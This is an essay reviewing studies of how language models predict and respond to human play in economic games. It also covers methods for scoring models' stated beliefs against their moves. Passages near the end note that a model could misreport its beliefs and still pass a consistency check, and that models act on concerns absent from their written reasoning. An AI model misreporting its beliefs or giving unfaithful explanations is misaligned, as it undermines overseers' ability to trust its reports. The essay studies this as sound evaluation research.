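In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects such a responder offers almost nothing. People usually offer 40 to 50 percent and often refuse offers they consider greedy.

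Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six language models propose divisions of amounts from $10 to $10,000, with either a human or another AI as the responder. Labelling the responder as human had no consistent effect. It raised the average offer by 27 percentage points in a DeepSeek model, 13 in the smaller of two Llama models, and about 7 in both GPT-5 mini and Mistral 7B. It made no significant difference in the larger Llama model, and it lowered the average offer by 24 points in Google's Gemma 3. If a small offer shows that the proposer expects the responder to act as game theory predicts, Gemma treated people as more rational than AIs.

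Kim also tested only one of these models, GPT-5 mini, which typically guessed 22 against humans and 0 against AIs. When it played for itself with $10 to divide, it offered about 7 percent to an AI and 18 percent to a person. As a responder, it would accept almost any amount, so its low offers to an AI like itself were close to the best choice. Araujo and Uhlig assume that people accept offers of at least 25 percent. On that assumption, the warranted gap between offers to people and offers to AIs is nearly 25 percentage points, while the model's gap was about 11.

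GPT-5 mini gave up 8 percent of the highest possible payoff against AIs and 60 percent against people, mainly because it offered people too little to be sure they would accept. The exact loss depends on the 25 percent threshold for people, which was assumed, not measured in this experiment. But the error is the opposite of what we would expect under Kim's interpretation, since the model overestimated how closely people behave like textbook players.

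Expecting people to refuse small offers does not imply a low opinion of their reasoning, because someone who turns down a dollar out of ten may understand the game perfectly and prefer to punish greed. In a revised version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig explain that even the models' very large offers, which look altruistic, reflect the risk of refusal.

The extreme offers may be specific to the models tested. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and two versions of Gemini. All five offered between 30 and 47 percent, close to what people offer.

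A general belief that AIs are better strategists than people would also have been wrong in at least one recent contest. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game where each player divides a limited force among several battlefields and wins the ones where they sent more than their opponent. No single division is best, so a good player has to anticipate how others will spread their forces. The human players did better than the language models, which often used simple, stereotyped divisions. People more often reasoned to a moderate depth that suited their opponents.

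### What the results cover

Kim names three limits of the study. It uses a single game, so the results may not carry over to other situations. Guesses cannot go below 0, so if a model already guesses 0 against other AIs, its guess cannot reflect higher expectations of AIs like itself. The results may also depend on the wording of the prompts, including the phrase "like you", the required answer format and the instruction to take a deep breath and think step by step.

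The study also has no prompt that leaves out the opponents' identity, so we can't tell whether the word "humans" raises the models' guesses or the words "AI models" lower them. If a model guesses 0 when the prompt doesn't mention its opponents, the human label makes it adjust to people. If it guesses 20, the AI label causes the change, and the gap is even weaker evidence of the model's opinion of people. Kim has published the models' written reasoning for all 4,200 runs, so other researchers can at least check what average a model predicted there before it gave its number.

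The results come from models available in October 2025, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. *BehaviorBench* tested some of the 2026 models in the same game, but only against recorded human players. The models saw the group's average from each earlier round and tried to win the next one. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 17 percent of the time, the highest rate among the 2026 models, but GPT-4.1, which Kim had also tested, did equally well. Claude Opus 5 won 16 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10 percent.

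These win rates are hard to interpret without the group sizes, because 17 percent would be good in a group of twenty and poor in a group of three. They also don't show whether the losing guesses were too high or too low, so a model that underrates people could have the same win rate as one that overrates them.

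## The claim that models overrate human rationality

Other economists have concluded from similar guesses that language models overestimate how rational people are. Alekseenko and colleagues had five models play sixteen guessing games that people had played in earlier studies, and the models usually guessed lower than the people had. But whether the models expected too much of people depends on how their guesses compare with the guess that would have won, which is not the average human guess.

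### Sixteen classic experiments

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each prompt gave the number of players, the target fraction and a short description of the opponents, such as undergraduates from various faculties. Every model answered every prompt 50 times without feedback, so it is fairest to compare their answers with people's first guesses.

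The original experiments supply an average human guess for six of the sixteen games. The models' average guesses were lower than the human averages in 28 of the 30 comparisons. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's article announcing the results, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, goes further, reporting that the models overestimate people's rationality, play "too smart" and often lose.

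A model could expect much more reasoning from people than they expect from each other and still be right about them. Nagel's students guessed 36.7 on average in the two-thirds game. If that was a best response, they expected the others to average about 56, which was almost 20 points too high, so they underestimated each other's reasoning.

The researchers also did not enter the models' guesses in any contest, so the study does not show how often the guesses would have lost. A guess of 16 would probably have lost in Nagel's classroom, because about a quarter of the students chose numbers closer to the target, but a guess of 22 would have had a good chance of winning.

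### The same guesses scored against the target number

Four of the games had 18 players, so the target number is a reasonable standard. The table compares each model's average guess with the target. The fraction is one half in the first row and two thirds in the others.

| Opponents | Human average | Target number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
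| Nagel's students, p = 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Nagel's students, p = 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory audiences | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Eighteen of the 20 model averages are below the human average, but only 11 are below the target number. Differences of three or four points mean little, since classrooms differ by that much. Of the 13 averages that miss the target by more than that, seven are too high and six are too low. If the guesses were best responses, the models underrated people's rationality about as often as they overrated it.

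The errors differ by model. Llama guessed too low in all four games, by more than 11 points in three of them. When GPT-4o sorted the models' written explanations by type, about 60 percent of Llama's either stated the equilibrium or reasoned all the way to 0, compared with 7 percent of GPT-4o's own. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly guessed too high. Claude was the most accurate, with an average error of about three points, although it overrated Nagel's students in the two-thirds game. Gemini guessed four points too high against the economics students and five too low against the game theory audiences.

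GPT-4o's two results against Nagel's students are hard to explain as a belief about how the students would play. Its guess was only two points from the target when p was 2/3, but seven points too high when p was 1/2. Those guesses would be best responses if it expected the students to average 34 in the first game and 42 in the second, but real students guessed ten points lower in the second game than in the first. GPT-4o may have taken one or two steps of reasoning from 50 in each game without working out what average would make its answer correct.

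Scoring against the human average would also reward the wrong models. An older Llama model with 405 billion parameters averaged 29.4 against the economics students, almost exactly the students' own average. It would score as nearly perfect on that measure, yet its guess was ten points above the target. Claude guessed nine points below the students' average and missed the target by just over one point. In tests by Alekseenko and colleagues, the models' averages differed from the human average in 93 percent of cases, but a perfectly calibrated player's average would have differed too.

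In the two games with only two players, 0 is a dominant strategy, but this reason appears in none of the models' 500 explanations. GPT-4o averaged 26 against a student and 17 against a conference participant, though its guess should not have depended on the opponent. A model that doesn't best-respond in these simple games may not do so in the larger ones, so those results also call for caution.

### "The same skills" as the opponents

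The prompt also told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge, intelligence and education. Alekseenko and colleagues included this because a model, unlike people in an experiment, has to be told who it is. But the instruction makes the models' guesses ambiguous.

A model could take the prompt as a request to play a first-year student. The right answer would then be whatever such a student would say, and the human average would be the right benchmark after all. By that standard, the models did badly in Nagel's two-thirds game, where their guesses were 14 to 34 points too low. However, this would mean that they imitated students poorly, not necessarily that they had a wrong belief about them.

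A model could also take the instruction as information about its opponents. If the model can follow the argument to 0, equally able opponents can too. A low guess would then be a sensible response to the prompt, even from a model that would expect much less of ordinary students.

Kim's prompts did not tell the model that it was like its opponents, and the typical guess against humans was still about 20, so that instruction may not have changed much. Deleting it would test this. Alekseenko and colleagues reworded their prompt in three ways, but every version included the instruction.

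Some of the guesses changed a lot when the game was reworded. With synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in Nagel's two-thirds game rose from 22.2 to 33.5, from slightly below the target to almost ten points above it. When the game became a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot, GPT-4o's guess against game theory audiences fell from 20.5 to 7.6, so it went from seeming to underrate them by a wide margin to seeming to overrate them. Claude's average in Nagel's two-thirds game stayed between 16 and 17 in all three versions.

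### How guesses moved with the description

All five models guessed lower against opponents who sounded more skilled. The size of the change can be checked for the economics students and the game theory audiences, whose target numbers are 6.8 points apart. Claude lowered its guess by 5.2 points and GPT-4o by 5.6, both close to that difference, although GPT-4o's guess was seven or eight points too high each time. GPT-4o mini lowered its guess by only 2.2 points, while Gemini and Llama lowered theirs by more than 15, over twice the difference between the targets.

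Some of this may come from how the audience was described. Alekseenko and colleagues describe the conference audience as game theorists in one place and as economists and psychologists who study decisions in another. A model told that the audience was made up of game theorists had more reason to guess low than one given the other description.

Another set of prompts described the opponents by their scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In a two-thirds game with 24 players, Claude guessed 27.9 against low scorers and 8.5 against high scorers. Gemini guessed 24.9 and 0.4, and Llama guessed 23.1 and 0.5. High scorers do guess lower than low scorers, but a guess of 0.4 makes sense only if the high scorers average less than 1, and even the conference audiences averaged 19. Gemini and Llama seem to have treated a high score as a sign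 of near-perfect reasoning.

The models were less accurate about emotions. They rightly guessed higher against angry opponents, but four of the five also guessed higher against sad opponents than against calm ones, although sadness hardly affects people's guesses. Against opponents described as neither angry nor sad, Gemini and Llama averaged almost exactly 0, as if these opponents were perfectly rational.

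### Predicting choices between gambles

A task with no opponents provides better evidence that models overrate people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models which of two gambles a person would choose. One might be $5 for certain and the other an even chance of $10 or nothing. They compared the predictions with real choices in 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

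The standard of rationality was expected value, by which a rational person always takes the gamble that pays more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions correlated 0.94 with this rule, where 1 is perfect agreement. People's actual choices correlated 0.48 with the rule. GPT-4o's predictions correlated only 0.61 with what people chose, and the best of the five models, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 0.64.

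These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. If 60 percent of people prefer one gamble, the best prediction for any single person is that gamble. A forecaster who knew that people were inconsistent would still make consistent predictions. Liu and colleagues also asked for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, which avoids this problem. GPT-4o's correlation with expected value fell to 0.85, still far above the human figure.

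Expected value is also a narrow standard of rationality. Someone who takes a certain $5 over an even chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average to avoid a risk, and economists don't normally count that as a mistake. The results show that the models expect people to calculate average payoffs and choose the highest, which is not quite the same as expecting them to be sensible.

The prompt may have encouraged this by describing the person's goal as maximising the dollars received. A model that took this literally would predict that the person would choose the gamble with the higher average payoff, regardless of what the model had learned about human attitudes to risk.

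GPT-4o also made the same predictions about a monkey. With step-by-step reasoning, these predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with expected value, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for predictions about men and women of various ages. The monkey predictions were also closer to people's actual choices, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the predictions about people.

GPT-4o therefore predicted that monkeys would follow expected value much more closely than people do. It probably worked out which gamble was better, then reported that answer with only a small adjustment for who was choosing. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the choice itself, its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, almost the same as its predictions about people. Most of the *Spektrum* readers who had solved the guessing game made a similar mistake.

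Without step-by-step reasoning, the result reverses. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.28 with expected value and GPT-4 Turbo's at 0.41, both below the human figure of 0.48. For GPT-4o this is partly noise, because the researchers ran each question only once. GPT-4 Turbo's answers best fit a mixture in which people usually weigh probabilities correctly but sometimes ignore them altogether. The same model can therefore overestimate or underestimate people's rationality in the same gambles, depending on whether it reasons step by step first.

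### The assumption that people make about each other

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from a choice to the preference behind it. In a 2017 psychology experiment by Jern and colleagues, people ranked 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Someone who takes a bag with only that sweet and leaves a bag with two others probably likes it a lot, while someone who had only one bag to choose from has revealed no preference.

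People's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a statistical model which assumes that choosers usually pick what they value most. GPT-4o's rankings, made with step-by-step reasoning, had a correlation of 0.95 with the statistical model's and 0.97 with people's. When choosers were avoiding electric shocks instead of picking sweets, the correlation between GPT-4o's rankings and people's fell to 0.87, and people's rankings also matched the statistical model's less closely.

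People interpret each other's choices as if others were rational, and GPT-4o does much the same. This may explain why a model's account of human behaviour can sound right to people and still be wrong about what they do.

The evidence for a shared mistake is also indirect. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices in the 9,831 gambles, so we don't know whether people's errors would have been as large as GPT-4o's. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to respond to risk in the same direction as they do, but less strongly. That error is towards expected value, but it may be smaller than GPT-4o's.

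### Do newer models predict people better?

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, which often answered without reasoning unless told to reason. Many current models reason by default, so the step-by-step results would be more relevant to them. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave gambles to 20 models and a matched group of people. Reasoning models stayed close to expected value, and framing the outcomes as gains or losses made little difference. Conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key reason the two types differ.

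*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. But when asked to act on an emotion, they were better than other models at shifting their choices the way that emotion shifts people's. One model wrote that expected value favoured a gamble, but avoided it because the user wanted it to show fear. Both studies measured the models' own choices, not their predictions about people. If newer models still predict others' choices from their own, as GPT-4o seemed to, they will overrate people's rationality even more.

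The *BehaviorBench* results for models from 2026 depend heavily on how the researchers asked. In one test, they gave a model the rules of an economic game, told it only that it was a player, and collected its first moves. In another, they asked it directly how a whole population's moves would be distributed. For both, they measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far the answers would have to shift on average to match the human distribution. Even a perfect match would score about 2, because samples differ by chance. The table gives averages over nine decisions in games that include the guessing game.

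| Model | Distance when it plays | Distance when it describes people's play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| Centaur | 16.9 | 32.3 |

The general-purpose models were far better at describing people than at playing like them. GPT-5.6 Sol's descriptions were also about a third closer to the truth than those of GPT-4.1, which is from 2025. But in the guessing game, GPT-5.6 Sol's own first guesses were 34.7 points from people's, compared with 25.1 for GPT-4.1. We would expect a distance that large if GPT-5.6 Sol answered close to 0 almost every time and people averaged about 35. Someone who saw only those guesses might conclude that the newer model understood people less well.

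Models have improved less at predicting individuals. When they saw a person's earlier guesses and had to predict the next one, GPT-4.1 missed by 10.6 points on average, GPT-5.6 Sol by 11.0 and Claude Opus 5 by 11.2. General-purpose models also underestimate how much people differ. Across all the tasks that compared distributions, the leading ones reproduced only 53 to 70 percent of the spread in human answers. This error is separate from overrating or underrating people's rationality, because a model can get the average right and still leave out the people who guess 0 or 90.

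Centaur, in the last row, is a language model further trained on data from psychology experiments. It reproduced 93 percent of the spread in human behaviour and ranked second of 20 models at matching human distributions, but eighteenth at predicting individuals. It also did very poorly at describing a distribution directly, so it seems able to use its knowledge of people only when it simulates a person.

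Training on human data did not make models good opponents either. Centaur won 4 percent of its guessing games against recorded human players, while the best general-purpose models won 17 percent. A version of Socrates, a family of models trained on social-science data, matched the distribution of people's first guesses most closely but won 2 percent. The typical human guess is usually well above the target, so a model that guesses as people do will usually lose.

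Training on more human data improves models' predictions, mostly for groups. *BehaviorBench* trained two open models on about 650,000 examples from games, surveys and research papers. The models' match with the distribution of human responses improved by 46 to 63 percent, but their predictions about individuals improved by only 4 to 12 percent. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, cites a similar gain from Socrates, where training brought a model's answers 36 percent closer to the distribution of people's responses in social-science experiments.

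### One model, errors in both directions

GPT-4o appears in both main studies. In the gambles, it predicted that people would follow expected value far more closely than they do. Against first-year economics students, it guessed 26. That guess is a best response only if the students average 40, but they averaged 29. If both results reflect its beliefs, GPT-4o overrated people's rationality in one task and underrated it in the other.

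This is possible because the two tasks measure different things. A gamble has an answer the model can calculate, and the model seems to assume that the person will reach the same answer. In the guessing game, the best answer depends on how far other people reason, so the model has to choose where to start and where to stop. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini starts from an average of 50, moves to 33 and stops at 22, without using any data on how students play.

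A fixed method like this can err in either direction, depending on the group. GPT-4o mini's average guesses stayed between 19 and 24 in all five two-thirds games with 18 or more players, while the targets in the three games where they are known ranged from 12 to 24. Its average guess was nearly right for Nagel's students but nine points too high for the game theory audiences.

People also depart from textbook rational play for different reasons in different games. In the ultimatum game they dislike greedy offers, and in the guessing game their reasoning is limited. A model may account for one of these tendencies but not the other. Alekseenko and colleagues warn that their finding doesn't hold everywhere, and cite a 2024 study by Gao and colleagues in which models played the money-request game with less sophistication than people.

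Teo argues for a single underlying cause, which is that models retrieve the textbook solution to a well-known game, while people's limited ability to calculate leads them away from it. This fits Llama's guesses near 0 and reasoning models' choices in gambles, but not all of the evidence Teo collects. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for people, even though the textbook solution is to defect.

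## Tests that use stated beliefs and payoffs

Most of the studies so far inferred a model's belief about people from its guess. Researchers can also ask the model for its belief directly, check whether its move fits that belief, and calculate what the move would have earned. They can do this without changing the rules of the game or the description of the opponents.

### Scoring a forecast of human play

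A researcher can name a group of people, ask the model what share of them will choose each action, and compare the answer with what they chose. This is better than asking only for the average guess in a number-guessing game, because the best guess can also depend on how people's guesses are spread out.

The comparison needs a proper scoring rule, which is a way of grading forecasts that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports exactly what they believe. If every other report has a worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper. *Calibration in Context* (2026) uses a popular strictly proper rule from 1950, the Brier score. For k possible actions it is

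Brier score = (y₁ − q₁)² + (y₂ − q₂)² + … + (y_k − q_k)²

where q₁ is the forecast probability of the first action, and y₁ is 1 if the person chose that action and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

Suppose 20 percent of a group guess below 15, 30 percent guess from 15 to 30, and 50 percent guess above 30. A model that overestimates how much people reason forecasts 50, 30 and 20 percent for the same ranges.

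| Person's guess | Real share | Model's forecast | Model's score | Score of an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | 20% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 15 to 30 | 30% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Above 30 | 50% | 20% | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Average over the group | | | 0.80 | 0.62 |

A forecaster who knows nothing and gives each range one third would average 0.67, so this model does worse than ignorance.

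Grading a forecast by the probability it gave to what the person actually did is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster can score higher by misreporting their beliefs. A forecaster who knew the real shares would average 0.38 by reporting them and 0.50 by claiming that everybody guesses above 30.

The Brier score doesn't show the direction of an error, so researchers also need to compare the forecast average with the actual average to see whether a model overrates or underrates people. The score also ignores the order of the actions. It penalizes wrongly moving 30 percentage points of probability from the highest range to the middle one as much as moving them to the lowest, although the second mistake would change the best guess more.

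### Calibration and telling groups apart

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the differences between people. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into parts that show this, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the split to other strictly proper rules with more than two outcomes:

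average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination here means the ability to tell cases apart, not unfair treatment. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by predicting the overall shares for everyone.

Suppose a population is half students and half game theorists. The table gives the percentages in the same three ranges, from low guesses to high.

| Forecast | Students | Game theorists | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Average score |
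|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for each group | 10, 30, 60 | 50, 30, 20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| The same for everyone | 30, 30, 40 | 30, 30, 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Overrates both groups | 30, 30, 40 | 70, 30, 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

The last two forecasters get the same score for different reasons. One is right about the population overall but doesn't distinguish students from game theorists, while the other knows exactly how the groups differ but overestimates how far everyone reasons. GPT-4o's guesses suggest that it underestimates how far people reason, since they differed by about the right amount between economics students and game theory audiences but were too high against both.

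### How to ask

Asking people for their beliefs can change how they then play. With a language model, researchers can ask for the belief in one conversation and the move in another, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) leaves the possible actions and payoffs out of the question about beliefs and averages five separate answers.

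Experimenters usually pay people according to a proper scoring rule, which gives them a reason to answer honestly. Yamin and colleagues point out that it is hard to offer a model a credible reward, so with models the rule only serves to score the answer.

Some researchers instead have a model play many times and compare the distribution of its moves with the distribution for human players, as Teo did in two games. But this measures how closely the model imitates people rather than its beliefs about how people will play.

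Scored forecasts of how people and machines will play can reveal a model's wrong beliefs about either group. If researchers ask again after showing the model some past play, they can also see whether it updates its beliefs as much as it should. But forecasts can't reveal a label effect that changes the model's move without changing its belief, or a mistake in working out the best response.

### Whether the move fits the belief

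Once a model has stated a distribution, researchers can calculate the best response to it and compare that with the model's move. In the guessing game, they can draw many imaginary groups of opponents from the stated distribution and find the number that wins most often.

People often fail this test. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 two-player games with three actions each and state how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was. On average, people failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, while someone choosing at random would fail in two thirds. The stated beliefs also showed deeper strategic thinking than the moves did, so a researcher who inferred beliefs from the moves would have concluded that people expected their opponents to be less strategic than their stated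 beliefs implied.

Forgetting their stated beliefs doesn't fully explain why people fail to best respond to them. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) kept each person's stated beliefs on the screen while they chose, and only 54 percent of the choices were best responses. Allowing for people who cared about the other player's payoff raised the rate to just 57 percent.

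One explanation is that people have no single belief to act on. In an experiment in Wolff and Folli's *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (2024), people who were asked for the same belief again seven seconds later often gave a different answer. Wolff and Folli suggest that an uncertain person makes a new estimate each time they need one. In their main experiment, 55 people chose among four boxes, trying to pick a different one from an earlier participant. About 68 percent of choices were best responses, and seeing more of the earlier participants' choices did not raise the rate. They think this is because information that contradicts a person's first impression can make them less certain.

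Language models that must answer without written reasoning can be just as inconsistent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated two-action games with random payoffs. The opponent chose between its actions with fixed probabilities, and the model had to name its move without writing anything else. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, achieved only 34 percent of the possible improvement over random play. All three models would have earned more by best-responding to the beliefs they stated.

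Part of the reason was that Llama preferred the action called "A". When A was the best response to its belief, Llama often chose it with a probability above 90 percent, but it chose B much less reliably when B was best. When the researchers swapped the labels, Llama still preferred whichever action was called "A". If the name of an action can change a model's move, the name of an opponent might too.

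Newer models do better. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, best-responding to its stated belief would have raised the expected payoff in 8.5 percent of the two-action games, but in 28.1 percent of the three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, mostly lost the preference for certain letters. The models that Zhang and Sarkar tested also reasoned first, and their moves usually fitted their written beliefs.

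This test can reveal a label effect, because a model that states the same distribution of guesses for humans and machines but guesses differently against them isn't acting on its stated beliefs alone. It can also reveal a model that responds badly to every opponent. It can't detect wrong beliefs, because a model that expects every human to guess 100 passes if it plays the best response to that belief.

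### Whether a stated belief is the one behind the move

All of this assumes that the model's stated belief was related to its move. Yamin and colleagues found a way to check this without knowing the model's goal. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about what its partner will do, then learning its decision as well shouldn't improve predictions of the partner's move. For example, if a model gives every human partner a 30 percent chance of cooperating but mostly cooperates with the ones who turn out to be cooperative, it must be using information that its stated belief leaves out.

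In four medical diagnosis tasks, every model tested failed this check to some degree. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting whether a patient had the condition by about 5 or 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 percent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. A strong model's stated probability is therefore a fairly good summary of the beliefs it acts on. Passing the check would not prove honesty, since a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

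Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who has a hidden role, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. From some of a model's answers, they inferred a single degree of belief and used it to predict the rest. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models were less consistent and often required a higher probability before acting when the same decision was described as a bet.

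Their results also show a drawback of asking about a model's beliefs in a separate conversation. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they had followed. A model may therefore state one belief in one conversation and act on a different one in another, much as Wolff and Folli's participants changed their answers within seconds. Averaging repeated answers gives the model's typical belief, but not the belief behind a particular move.

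The reasoning a model writes before its move may seem a better record because it comes from the same conversation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against simple programs. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. Its view of the opponent usually settled first, and its choice near the end. Changes in its view of the opponent also predicted later changes in its choice better than the reverse, which suggests that the reasoning was more than a justification added afterwards.

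But a model's stated belief can change within a single round's reasoning, so the result depends on which sentence a researcher reads. In 94.6 percent of the rounds that the model ended with the wrong idea about a tit-for-tat opponent, it had held the right one earlier in the same reasoning. The researchers also found signs in the model's internal activity of concerns it never wrote down, such as fear of exploitation. Zhang and Sarkar cite earlier studies in which models acted on details of the prompt that their explanations did not mention. The word "human" could be such a detail, so an explanation that doesn't mention it is weak evidence that it had no effect.

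Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to read its beliefs from that activity. Sobotka and colleagues trained simple statistical models to do this, and in four of five comparisons the estimates were closer to the truth than the language model's stated beliefs. However, they trained the statistical models on the correct answers, so their success shows that the information was available inside the language model, but not that the language model believed it in the ordinary sense.

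### What a move costs

Payoffs show how much an error matters. Researchers can take recorded human choices and calculate

payoff loss = payoff of the best response against these people − payoff of the model's move

Researchers can also replace the model's move against humans with the move it makes against machines. If that move earns more against the same people, the model would have done better to ignore that they were human.

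Kim's models typically guessed 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. In a large-group game that pays by distance from the target, 20 would have missed the Bonn students' target by 4.5 points and 0 by 24.5. Even against *Financial Times* readers, the group against whom 20 looked most biased, 20 would have missed by 7.4 points and 0 by 12.6. Guessing 0 is better than guessing 20 only when the target is below 10, as it was for some of the Bonn students by their fourth round. These models were therefore right to treat first-time human players differently from machines.

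That does not show that they adjusted by the right amount. Against the Bonn students, any guess between 0 and 49 is closer to the target than 0. A model would guess 45 if it predicted that the students would average 67.5. That prediction would greatly underestimate their reasoning, but the guess would still do better than treating them as machines.

Recorded choices are enough for this calculation only if the game is played once. In a repeated game, people would have responded to a different move in later rounds, so researchers need new opponents or a good model of how people react. Sobotka and colleagues used programs as opponents, as did *Tracking Representations*, so their results don't show what models lose against people. Araujo and Uhlig had to assume which offers people accept in the ultimatum game, and recorded human responses could replace that assumption.

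An AI can lose payoff because it has a wrong belief about people, fails to update that belief, responds to the opponent's label or makes an arithmetic error, and the size of the loss doesn't show which. A wrong belief about machines affects the loss against machines but not the loss against humans, so researchers need to calculate both.

### When a large error costs almost nothing

Sometimes a badly wrong belief barely affects the payoff. In the earlier game, A earns 10 points against C and none against D, while B always earns 4. If people play C 45 percent of the time, A earns 4.5 points on average. A player who thinks people play C only 5 percent of the time chooses B and earns 4, so an error of 40 percentage points lowers the player's average payoff by only half a point.

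The model in *Tracking Representations* correctly identified a random opponent only 26 percent of the time, but gave the best move against it an average probability of 87 percent. Defecting is the best reply to a random opponent, and the model tended to defect whenever it was unsure. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, the same habit lowered the model's payoff because the opponent retaliated.

The economist Glenn Harrison raised this problem, known as the flat maximum critique, in 1989. It also affects the test of whether moves fit beliefs. Alempaki and colleagues found that people failed to best-respond mostly when their options had similar expected payoffs, and less often as the difference grew. A model whose move doesn't fit its stated belief when little is at stake may just be choosing imprecisely. Games in which a wrong belief greatly reduces the payoff give better evidence, and researchers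 should report how much payoff each failure lost as well as the number of failures.

### The outcome test and its flaw

Economists use a related method, called the outcome test, to look for discrimination. Comparing how often a bank approves loans for two groups can mislead, because the bank may know relevant facts about applicants that the researcher doesn't. Gary Becker proposed comparing the results of the decisions instead. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may have approved only the safest minority applicants. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) calls the outcome test one of the most popular ways to detect discrimination.

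The same test could apply to a model that decides which partners to cooperate with. If the humans it cooperates with reciprocate more often than the machines do, it may be applying a stricter standard to humans. But only the results for partners who barely met the standard show what it is, and those can be very different from the average. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

Suppose a model correctly estimates each partner's chance of cooperating and trusts those whose chance is above some minimum. In the example below, each group contains equal numbers of two kinds of partner.

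| Case | Partners | Chances of cooperating | Minimum the model requires | Success rate among those it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard | Humans | 40% or 90% | 50% | 90% |
| | Machines | 40% or 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Stricter with humans | Humans | 55% or 75% | 70% | 75% |
| | Machines | 55% or 95% | 50% | 75% |

In the first case, the outcome test suggests that the model is biased against humans, even though it requires the same chance of cooperating from everyone. In the second, the test finds no bias, even though the model trusts machines with a 55 percent chance of cooperating but not humans with the same chance.

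Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that the outcome test could also give misleading results on real data, in their case 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. They proposed a threshold test, which jointly estimates the minimum standard for each group and the distribution of risk within that group.

Average winnings can mislead in a similar way. A model may win more often against humans than against machines because the humans are easier to beat, even if it underrates them and could have won more.

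Researchers can look for a language model's minimum standard more directly by asking it to estimate each partner's chance of cooperating, then finding the lowest estimate at which the model itself cooperates. Smolin and Wilder estimated thresholds of this kind for medical and other decisions. If a model requires a higher estimated chance of cooperation from humans than from machines when the payoffs are the same, that is a label effect. If it requires the same chance from both but its estimates for humans are too low, it has a wrong belief about people. The outcome test can't separate these two explanations, even when it correctly detects unequal treatment.

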